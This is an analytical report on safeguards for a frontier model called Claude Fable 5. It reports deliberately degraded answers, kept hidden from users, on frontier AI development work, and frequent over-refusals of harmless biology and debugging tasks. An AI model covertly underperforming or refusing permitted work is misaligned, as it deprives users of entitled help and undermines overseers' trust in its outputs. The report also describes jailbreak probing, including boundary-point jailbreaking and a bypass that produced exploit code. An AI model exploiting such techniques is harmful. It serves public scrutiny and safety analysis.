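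If this reconstruction is right, Fable passed one fewer task than GPT-5.5 even among the tasks where no classifier intervened, so the safeguards alone don't explain why it came second. The lower pass rate on diverted tasks doesn't measure how much switching to Opus hurt performance, because those were different tasks and may have been harder.

#### Leaving the refusals out

Some comparisons exclude refused tasks. Tessl, which sells tools for programming agents, scored Fable 5 at 92.9 and Opus 4.8 at 92.0 on 917 scenarios that both models completed. It excluded 26 that Fable refused and Opus finished. Counting those 26 as zero for Fable would lower its average to about 90.3. Opus would then be ahead if it averaged more than about 32 on them, which seems likely given its other scores.

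Evaluators also had to search logs to find out which model they had tested, because Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it didn't want Anthropic to keep its secret questions for 30 days.

### The June suspension and the July classifier

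Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, three days after Fable 5's launch. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

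Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only the safety margin. Every other model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the incident down, but the argument is good, since a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks something weaker models already do freely. A safety margin can work as intended and still produce an alarming report, because outsiders see only that someone got past the filter. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity that would consider, among other things, how much an attacker gains over existing tools.

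The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the new classifier improved safety only slightly, and its main benefit was to let Anthropic sell the model again.

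Anthropic was already sending most biology requests to Opus before the government stepped in, which counts against Osmani's theory that the government review caused the strange biology flags by making the filter more sensitive. The review may explain some of the hacking flags.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* shows what the new classifier may have cost programmers. Mercor, which runs its own tests of AI agents, compared the June and July versions:

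| Type of work | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from the records of running systems | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable's score on the test that combines the two kinds of programming fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable lost roughly half its lead. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier but doesn't report how many tasks were sent to Opus. The results support this explanation because almost all of the loss was in debugging, where Anthropic had warned of more false positives. An engineer investigating a server failure would have noticed the change, though a consultant preparing slides probably wouldn't have.

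### The August rewrite of the biology rules

Anthropic announced on 7 August that it had rewritten the biology rules. It described permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. As a result, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% overall across its products, though the reduction in any one product could be larger or smaller.

Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

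The size of the reduction suggests that most biology fallbacks at launch were false positives, even by Anthropic's later standard. If the old classifier sent 100 biology requests to Opus and the new one sends 15 of the same requests, Anthropic now considers around 85 of the 100 acceptable, unless the new classifier misses many that it should catch.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A virologist may have noticed no difference, although a reader of the August announcement might have expected 85% fewer interruptions in any biological work.

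In *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on data analysis and found that it still refused harmless as well as dangerous tasks. On most of the tests, the majority of refusals came after the model had started work. Before a typical one of these later refusals, Fable had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file of a type commonly used for data on individual cells. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the block, and it recommends turning on a fallback so that the work isn't lost.

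### The September changes for hacking requests

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, came with looser hacking safeguards. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The same announcement also calls this 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct flags, so the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

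Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. In June, Anthropic had listed searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests its classifiers were supposed to block. From September, Fable 5.1 could search for vulnerabilities, though it still couldn't write exploits for them. This kind of change lowers the number of interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling defenders from attackers. It may well have helped customers more than better accuracy would have. At the code-review firm, a customer who asks whether an attacker could get past her login routine now has a better chance of getting an answer from Fable. If she asks for a working attack to prove it, the request should go to Opus.

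In *Agents on Rails*, the outside testers Kryukov and Petrov (2026) remarked of Fable 5.1 that "it does security work now". They gave it a set of tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular system for building websites, and it solved 58 of 63 runs, level with the best model they had tested.

Other security work remained off limits. Fable 5.1 still passed penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to Opus, along with searches for flaws in compiled programs. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals were still frequent on tasks close to biology or hacking. This time it used both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks:

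| Test | Tasks that used a fallback | Score with fallback | Those tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Almost three-quarters of these tasks needed a fallback, so a company that bought Fable 5.1 for this work would often have been using Opus. SRE work is similar to the debugging that suffered in Mercor's July test, so the high fallback rate suggests that the September changes left much of that problem in place. However, the lowest score slightly understates Fable's performance, because a task can count as a failure even if Opus took over only near the end.

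In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difficult coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Fable's stricter safeguards lowered its score by about five points, even though Opus handled the tasks that its classifiers flagged and made up part of the loss. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

Axios presented the new safeguards, along with lower prices and stricter privacy for businesses, as part of an effort to keep customers. Commercial pressure and fairness to biologists both favored changing the safeguards.

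Fable 5.2, which followed in November, kept the basic arrangement, and it remains in place in December 2026.

### Whether the looser classifiers miss more

Anthropic attributes the August improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless biology from dual-use work, which would allow fewer false positives without more false negatives. But Anthropic also moved the boundary, which narrowed the safety margin and could let more harmful requests through. After retraining, Anthropic checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the company published no false negative rate from before or after the change.

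The evidence Anthropic has published mostly concerns jailbreaks. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and didn't find one, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside partner sent harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two organisations to test the hacking safeguards and the security company Gray Swan to run automated tests. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

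These good results make an obvious weakness in the hacking safeguards unlikely. They don't show how often a patient attacker can pass off one step of a dangerous project as ordinary research, which is the risk Anthropic emphasises in biology. OpenAI did publish a detection rate for the hacking classifier on GPT-5.3-Codex. If Anthropic published a similar figure for each version of Fable's biology classifier, measured on the same requests, outsiders could tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

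## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 and their withdrawal

Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Fable 5's hacking or biology classifiers passed a request to Opus. But for requests that could help build the most advanced language models, it designed Fable to give worse answers without notifying the user or the developer. Anthropic disclosed this policy in a technical document on 9 June 2026, the day of the release, and gave up the secrecy the following evening.

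### What the system card said

The policy was on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page safety report that came with the model. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay, reproduces the original. Anthropic wrote that it had added interventions to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at frontier language-model development. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that runs a model's first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

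The limit would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic said it might change the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or make small changes to its weights. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and leave the vast majority of coding work unchanged.

These two percentages imply a much higher rate of intervention for the organisations concerned than across all traffic. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the interventions, Fable would weaken 30% of its answers to them. AI companies probably send far more requests than the average customer, so the true share could be much lower, though still well above 0.03%. The estimate also includes any requests the system flagged by mistake, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for those.

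Anthropic said it limited Fable because the model might help other companies more quickly build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards, though Anthropic was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban mainly restrains people who respect it, and Anthropic did not want to help those most willing to break it.

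The hidden limit is easy to confuse with Anthropic's measure against distillation, which it announced openly:

| | Distillation safeguard at launch | Hidden limit at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training another model on Claude's answers | Getting Claude's help to build another model |
| Response to a flagged request | Opus 4.8 answered | Fable answered less well |
| Notice to the user | Yes | No |
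| Included in the launch post | Yes | No |

Someone distilling Claude might send thousands of ordinary maths questions without mentioning AI, while an engineer who asks for help with a training system might never train anything on the reply. The two measures were also confused with the later, visible policy. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the original limit switched people to a less capable model, which the system card had expressly ruled out.

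### Three ways to weaken an answer

Changing the prompt is the simplest of the three methods. The provider could add a line telling the model to stick to general principles, which works much like an injected reminder. The provider can also remove or rewrite text.

Steering leaves the text alone. As a model reads, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for instance by averaging the activations for examples that show the trait and subtracting the average for examples that don't. The result is a steering vector, *v*. While the model writes, the provider adds a multiple of it to the activations *h*:

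*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength and direction of the push. A large value can make the model incoherent, so the provider has to choose one that changes the intended behaviour without harming the model's other behaviour.

The last method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones as they are. In a common version, the provider replaces a large table of weights *W* with

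*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. With *B* 8 columns wide and *A* 8 rows high, the addition needs only 160,000, or 0.16% as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the model and apply the extra weights only to flagged requests.

Anthropic introduced its list with "such as" and didn't say which methods it used. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the first design only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The launched version caused no more apparent distress than the unrestricted model showed. Anthropic didn't publish measurements of how much worse the limit made Fable's answers, or whether it damaged answers to harmless questions.

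### From page 13 to an apology

In its launch post, Anthropic listed the areas covered by the classifiers as hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised that users would be told whenever a request in these areas went to Opus. This was true of those three areas, but the post gave no hint of a fourth limit that worked differently. A customer who read only the post would reasonably conclude that Fable always announced its limits.

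Readers found the passage within hours. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Willison believes it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind, which is right if he means interventions intended to make the model worse at a task. Anthropic had already described response steering, which adds unseen instructions to prompts, but presented it as a way to prevent harmful answers.

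Critics made two kinds of complaint, and the reversal addressed only one. Some objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for the other areas, and said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work.

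Others objected to the limit itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, who said that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would still advance and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about medical researchers who build AI models.

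Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The system card dated 11 June describes the hidden version as replaced and records the substitution in its list of changes, but it does not show what the original passage said.

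After the reversal, Anthropic also gave a reason that the original passage had not mentioned. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most from them, and that the limit kept Claude from eroding this lead, for instance by optimising an adversary's chips. This may have been part of the thinking all along, but researchers had spent two days arguing about AI safety without having been told about it.

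### The case for keeping a limit secret

When blocks are visible, an attacker can send a request, see whether the classifier stops it, change a few words and try again. The UK AI Security Institute has automated this process in a method called boundary point jailbreaking. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the method found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

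With a visible block, an attacker learns from one request whether a wording triggers it. A hidden limit removes that signal, so he has to compare success rates over many runs. If the full model completes a task in 60% of attempts and the weakened model in 50%, he would need about 385 runs of each of two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

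The protection shrinks as the limit gets stronger, though. If the success rate fell from 60% to 30%, about 40 runs of each would be enough, which a company that can train a frontier model could easily afford. A limit mild enough to stay hidden from such a company therefore doesn't slow it down much. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* predicted that Chinese developers would learn the pattern in a few hours and treat weakened answers as refusals. Another replied that people who have never seen Fable's best work on these tasks may not recognise a worse version. The reply is the stronger argument on the first day, but it weakens as people gain experience with the model.

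Anthropic's main argument for hiding the limits was that this would reduce false positives. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it needs a wide safety margin. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and launch it sooner, "with very few false positives". This fits what happened with biology, where the visible classifier blocked schoolbook questions for two months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi accepts the reasoning and says the hidden limit was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged purely by the answers people would receive.

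He also quotes researchers who were already changing their wording to suit the filters. One said Fable worked for his interpretability research as long as he mentioned safety every six words and never said "improve". The researcher was probably joking, but someone with worse intentions could experiment with wording in the same way.

### What the secrecy cost

Users can't report a mistake they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that Anthropic's classifiers have improved in large part because users complained, and argues that a hidden limit removes both the information in those complaints and the pressure to act on it. The pressure would have mostly disappeared, but Anthropic would have kept some of the information, since it stores Fable traffic for 30 days and can review flagged requests. Even so, a reviewer can't easily tell whether a request to speed up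 a training run came from a graduate student or a rival laboratory, which a student who knew about the limit could have explained.

The limit also threatened research that depends on Fable. Evaluators complained about the visible fallbacks, but they could separate the tasks that Fable completed from those that Opus took over, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* did. Under the hidden limit, a test of how well Fable does AI research would have combined full and weakened performance, in unknown proportions, into a single score. In an ordinary experiment, a researcher who used a poor training setting suggested by Fable might wrongly conclude that her idea doesn't work.

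Critics called this sabotage, a stronger description than the system card's. Anthropic said that Claude would still respond helpfully, and the passage doesn't say that Fable would insert errors. However, it didn't rule out subtly bad answers, which count as less effective just as vague ones do. AI safety researchers had particular reason to worry because much of their work, such as studying how training changes a model's behaviour, closely resembles frontier development. The essay's author had spoken to safety researchers and reports that almost none could tell whether the limit would affect their work, and that they were very hesitant to use Fable as a result.

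Outsiders also could not have noticed if the limit had spread to more subjects. The published scope has changed since June. Pretraining pipelines were among the original examples, but Anthropic now lists distributed training, chip design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" (kernels are the low-level routines that run on a chip). The new example fits the national-security explanation. Since both lists only give examples, the rule may not have changed, but a developer can now check the list and see when a request falls under it.

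The cost that probably mattered most fell on people whom the limit never touched. Suppose 5% of Fable's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the hidden limit spoils another 0.03%. Then only about one poor answer in 170 is due to the limit:

0.03 / (5 + 0.03) ≈ 0.6%

Neither a programmer nor an engineer who works on training systems could check whether Anthropic was to blame for a bad answer. The programmer would nearly always be wrong to blame it, but the engineer would have better grounds for suspicion. thezvi considers a visible limit that affects ten times as many requests less disruptive than a hidden one that causes worry about 3% of requests and perhaps half of all organisations. His numbers are only illustrations, but the safety researchers' behaviour supports him, since they held back from using the model without any evidence that it had given them worse answers.

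thezvi also raises a difficulty for the critics. Every AI company already inhibits some answers through training, in ways that users can't see and that the company itself may not fully understand. The difference is that training affects everyone who uses the model. Evaluators can measure the result, and their measurements hold for other customers who use the model in the same way. A limit that switches on for selected requests can leave the published scores untouched while making the product worse for a particular customer.

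Anthropic's own system card assesses a similar risk, that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. A researcher at one of those companies would struggle to tell whether Claude had spoiled the work on its own initiative or Anthropic had arranged for it to do the work badly. The hidden limit therefore made it harder for outsiders to spot the failure that Anthropic was testing for.

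### Why biology and hacking got visible limits

Anthropic hid the limit in the area where it was least sure of the harm, rather than where misuse is most dangerous. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle in a footnote, since one would expect the reverse if secrecy makes a safeguard harder to beat. For example, a hidden limit could have made Fable pretend to search a program for vulnerabilities and return only the obvious ones, and an attacker would have had trouble telling this from an honest failure.

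Anthropic hasn't directly explained why it would stop the model on biology but weaken its answers on AI development, though there are sensible reasons for the difference. A weakened answer about a biological weapon may still contain the one step an attacker lacks, so stopping the model is safer. Anthropic describes the possible harm from misuse in biology as catastrophic. With AI development, the aim was to avoid speeding up rivals, and a slightly worse answer partly does that.

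Mistakes would also be more dangerous in the other two fields. If Fable gave the code-review firm a less thorough check of a login routine without disclosing it, the firm could tell its customer that the code was secure when it still had a vulnerability. A doctor could also act on a poor answer about a drug. With an open handover to Opus, the firm and the doctor would at least know that a weaker model did the work.

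These reasons justify Anthropic's decision not to hide the biology and hacking limits, but they don't justify hiding the limit on AI development, since a researcher can also waste months on a bad answer about a training system. Anthropic probably hid that limit because it had no visible safeguard ready for AI development and didn't want to delay the launch. It had run classifiers on weapons and hacking requests for some time, and it said that making a visible safeguard robust "takes time to get right". That answers Lambert's question about the missing classifier, but it also means that Anthropic's customers were to get worse answers because of its schedule, without being told.

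### Whether openness brought more false positives

Anthropic warned that the visible version of the limits would flag harmless requests more often because it had to withstand probing, and promised to keep the period of extra flagging as short as possible. It told people to report mistakes through a command in Claude Code, the thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for API requests.

The public evidence doesn't show whether false positives increased, or by how much. Anthropic published no false positive rate for the hidden limit or for the classifier that replaced it. One commenter on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which looks like a false positive. He said the work was so good that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. A rise in such complaints after 11 June would prove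 little, because nobody could have complained about the hidden limit's mistakes.

By September, when Anthropic began charging for these refusals, it was reporting that few of them were false positives. If that is accurate, any disruption to harmless users from making the limits visible was either small or short-lived. That would considerably weaken the case for hiding the limits, because Anthropic's main argument for doing so was that it spared harmless users. But reporting few false positives also helps Anthropic justify the charges, and outsiders can't check the report.

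### Whether an outsider could have noticed

The critics learned about the limit from the system card, not from Fable's answers. Research on a related problem suggests that it would have been very hard to find any other way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how customers could tell whether a company selling access to a model had secretly substituted a cheaper one. They tested several methods, often using quantised models, copies that store each weight less precisely to save memory.

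| Method | Result | Problem in the case of Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Models gave their family name but rarely reliable technical details | It would have said Fable, correctly |
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50% accuracy on quantised copies, no better than guessing | The limit altered the same model |
| Compare benchmark scores | Nearly identical for many quantised copies | Most benchmarks would never trigger the limit |
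| Compare the probabilities assigned to each token | The strongest software method | Requires data and a reference copy that Anthropic doesn't provide |

In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, style classifiers distinguished different companies' models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. They would therefore have a fair chance of detecting that Opus had replaced Fable throughout. A small change to one model is much harder to detect. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on the MMLU exam questions and its quantised copy scored 77.84%, a difference that a customer would not notice.

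Changes that affect only some answers are even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues also used a statistical test that compares many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy and measures how far the two sets differ. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets to see how often chance produces a gap that large. When only 20% of the answers came from the altered model, the test detected the change about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would falsely flag an unaltered service. The Fable limit was meant to affect 0.03% of traffic. An investigator could raise that share by asking only about training systems, but would first have to suspect that the limit applied to that subject.

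Repeating a request and looking for differences doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, using settings that should make a model choose the most likely token every time. The answers never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause this.

The token probabilities are more revealing, because even small changes to the weights alter them. But Anthropic's API didn't supply these probabilities in March 2025, when Cai and colleagues compared providers. The method also requires a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and nobody outside Anthropic and its hosting partners can run Fable.

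Later research has concentrated on resellers, whose answers can be compared with those of a genuine service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a "fingerprint" of each model from a reference service and checks whether a reseller's answers match it. Its main test covers 16 models from 10 families. It also estimates what share of requests a reseller passes to a substitute, and looks at services that run the right model with changed settings. The method could help a developer who buys Claude from an unknown intermediary. It would do little to detect a hidden limit imposed by Anthropic, because the reference fingerprint would normally come from Anthropic's own service and would already include the limit's effects.

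Cai and colleagues see more promise in special hardware that produces a signed record of which software and weights it is running. In their test on a small model, this reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was handling 64 requests at once. A provider would have to agree to use the hardware, and customers could interpret the record only if they could inspect the software it describes. Inspection would fully expose a hidden safeguard, so a company that wanted to keep one would have a strong reason to refuse.

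For now, developers have to rely on the provider to disclose limits like Fable's. Outsiders detected OpenAI's rerouting because the logs listed the model that answered. Checking the logs would not have revealed Fable's limits, because Fable would still have been the model answering.

### What EU law requires providers to tell developers

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to prepare documentation for developers who intend to integrate a model into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area, so these rules are relevant to Fable.

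Annex XII sets out the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is intended for, and the kinds of system it can be part of
- the rules on acceptable use, and the licence
- the release date and the ways the provider distributes the model
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
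- the technical means a developer needs to integrate the model
- information about the training data, including its origin

The annex does not mention safety classifiers, substitute models or changes made while the model is running. The rules on acceptable use come closest, but a developer can learn from them only what the provider forbids, not what happens to a request that seems to break them.

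The broader duty in Article 53 probably requires a provider to disclose that it has deliberately made a model worse at a whole class of work. That is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, and a developer who doesn't know about it lacks a good understanding of the model. The duty to keep documentation current suggests that a provider should also disclose a limit it adds after release. A provider could reply that an altered prompt is part of the service around the model, not the model itself, since the Act treats models and systems separately. That argument is harder to make for extra weights, which change the model.

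Even on the broader reading, the duty is to provide documentation, and it doesn't require a notice each time a provider alters an answer. It also lets providers protect trade secrets, which they might invoke to keep the details vague. Anthropic could argue that page 13 of the system card met the requirement, since it gave the subject, possible methods and expected scale of the limits. Providers owe the duty only to developers who integrate the model into their own systems, so it doesn't extend to a scientist who uses Claude Code for her research.

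These duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission's power to fine providers for breaching them was not due to begin until August 2026, two months after Anthropic's reversal. If Anthropic had kept the hidden limit, the code-review firm could have argued under Article 53 that it should be told the limit existed, but it would have had a much weaker claim to be told which of its customers' answers the limit had changed.

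## Proving who you are to be blocked less often

Telling customers about a limit lets them plan around it, but it doesn't help a penetration tester whose daily work consists of requests that Fable passes to Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI offer such users verified access, loosening some safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

They check the customer because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. One prompt in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An administrator might send this prompt to confirm that her repair worked, and a criminal might send the same prompt to break into sites that nobody has repaired. By default, OpenAI blocked the request or GPT-5.5 offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions.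 For a verified customer, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a test server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would do that.

Verification also changes how likely a classifier's flag is to be correct. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests were harmful, and about 1.8% of the flags were correct. If verified customers send harmful requests a tenth as often, the same classifier raises 9 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones per million requests, so only 0.18% of its flags are correct. Blocking every flagged request from this group makes little sense unless missing a single harmful request could be catastrophic.

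Evidence about the sender can also be false. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes people who hid their location and the purpose of their work. One reportedly used an automatically generated account and reached Claude through computers in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, which made it harder to tell who had sent them.

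### Anthropic's three levels for security work

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) in April 2026, at first with a single level of access. According to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one company in September, approval unblocked basic penetration testing and hunting for flaws that carry a reward. In October Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

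| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | None |

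An individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Defense applicants must also confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys every seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys.

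The Red Team tier also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of experience, such as a testing accreditation. Specialized applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic and the US government review these applications together. The security rules matter because anyone who steals a verified account also gets its permissions.

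Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards don't change either. Anthropic warns that while it refines the classifiers, they may still block permitted work by approved customers.

Some of the remaining blocks come from how a company assigns its access. On most business products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to the right people. In Anthropic's developer console, a company that exceeds its Red Team or Specialized user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Every administrator counts towards the total.

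#### Why the code-review firm can't simply verify itself

By default, approval covers only security work on an organisation's own code and systems. So under this approval the code-review firm could test its own website, but not answer a customer who asks whether an attacker could get past her login routine. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

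The firm could apply to run a managed service, in which its staff question Claude and send the customer a finished report. It could also apply, at the Defense level only, to offer a "constrained product", in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Either would replace the chat assistant it sells now. Some third-party platforms let customers link their own Anthropic accounts and apply for verification individually. That would suit the firm better, because Anthropic would know who was asking, but the firm's platform would first have to support it.

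### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is OpenAI's new name for Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme behind the identity checks in Codex. It has two levels, Blue and Red. Individual applicants need a paid plan and must pass an identity check, which rejects anyone under 18. They must also turn on stricter login settings and register a physical security key; a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Organisations apply through a separate process.

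Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for hacking, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but they need another approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Under the rules for GPT-5.5, verified customers still couldn't get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

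OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a target time for decisions. Its support staff can't override a failed check or explain what caused it. OpenAI once removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those customers had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

As with Anthropic's programme, developers can have approval without using it. On the API, they must select Daybreak in each request. If they don't, at least one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, applies its standard safeguards. An ordinary answer doesn't confirm that the setting worked.

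### Biologists wait for a wider programme

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and development, though the hacking safeguards stay on. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had joined. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, it was available only to US organisations. Anthropic was working with the US government to expand the programme and expected to open enrolment soon. The release announcement didn't give entry requirements or an approval time, so virologists had much less information to plan with than security engineers did.

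OpenAI restricts its equivalent to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist working alone seems unable to get access at either company.

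### Thirty days of stored conversations

A provider can learn some things about a sender only by comparing requests over time. An attacker can split a project into requests that each look harmless, and a provider that deletes every conversation immediately can't connect them later. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic gave this as a reason for storing all traffic to Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. It promised not to train new models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It also promised to log every time a person looks at the data, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases".

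The rule was a problem for customers who had promised confidentiality to others. Suppose a law firm had told its clients that no supplier would keep copies of their documents. It couldn't have used Fable 5 even to proofread a contract, because the rule covered all requests, not just flagged ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation had declined to test Fable 5 because of the same rule. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation said it would publish results if it could run the test without handing over its secret questions.

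The refusal was reasonable. A secret test is useful only while model developers haven't seen the answers or trained on the questions, and deleting the data after 30 days can't undo a leak. Anthropic had promised not to train on the data, but an independent test is less convincing if its integrity depends on a promise from the company it assesses. Because of the refusal, however, customers lost an independent measurement of the model.

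Anthropic changed its approach in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. This protects confidentiality but relies on the customer to investigate its own employees. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible enterprise customers use Fable without data retention.

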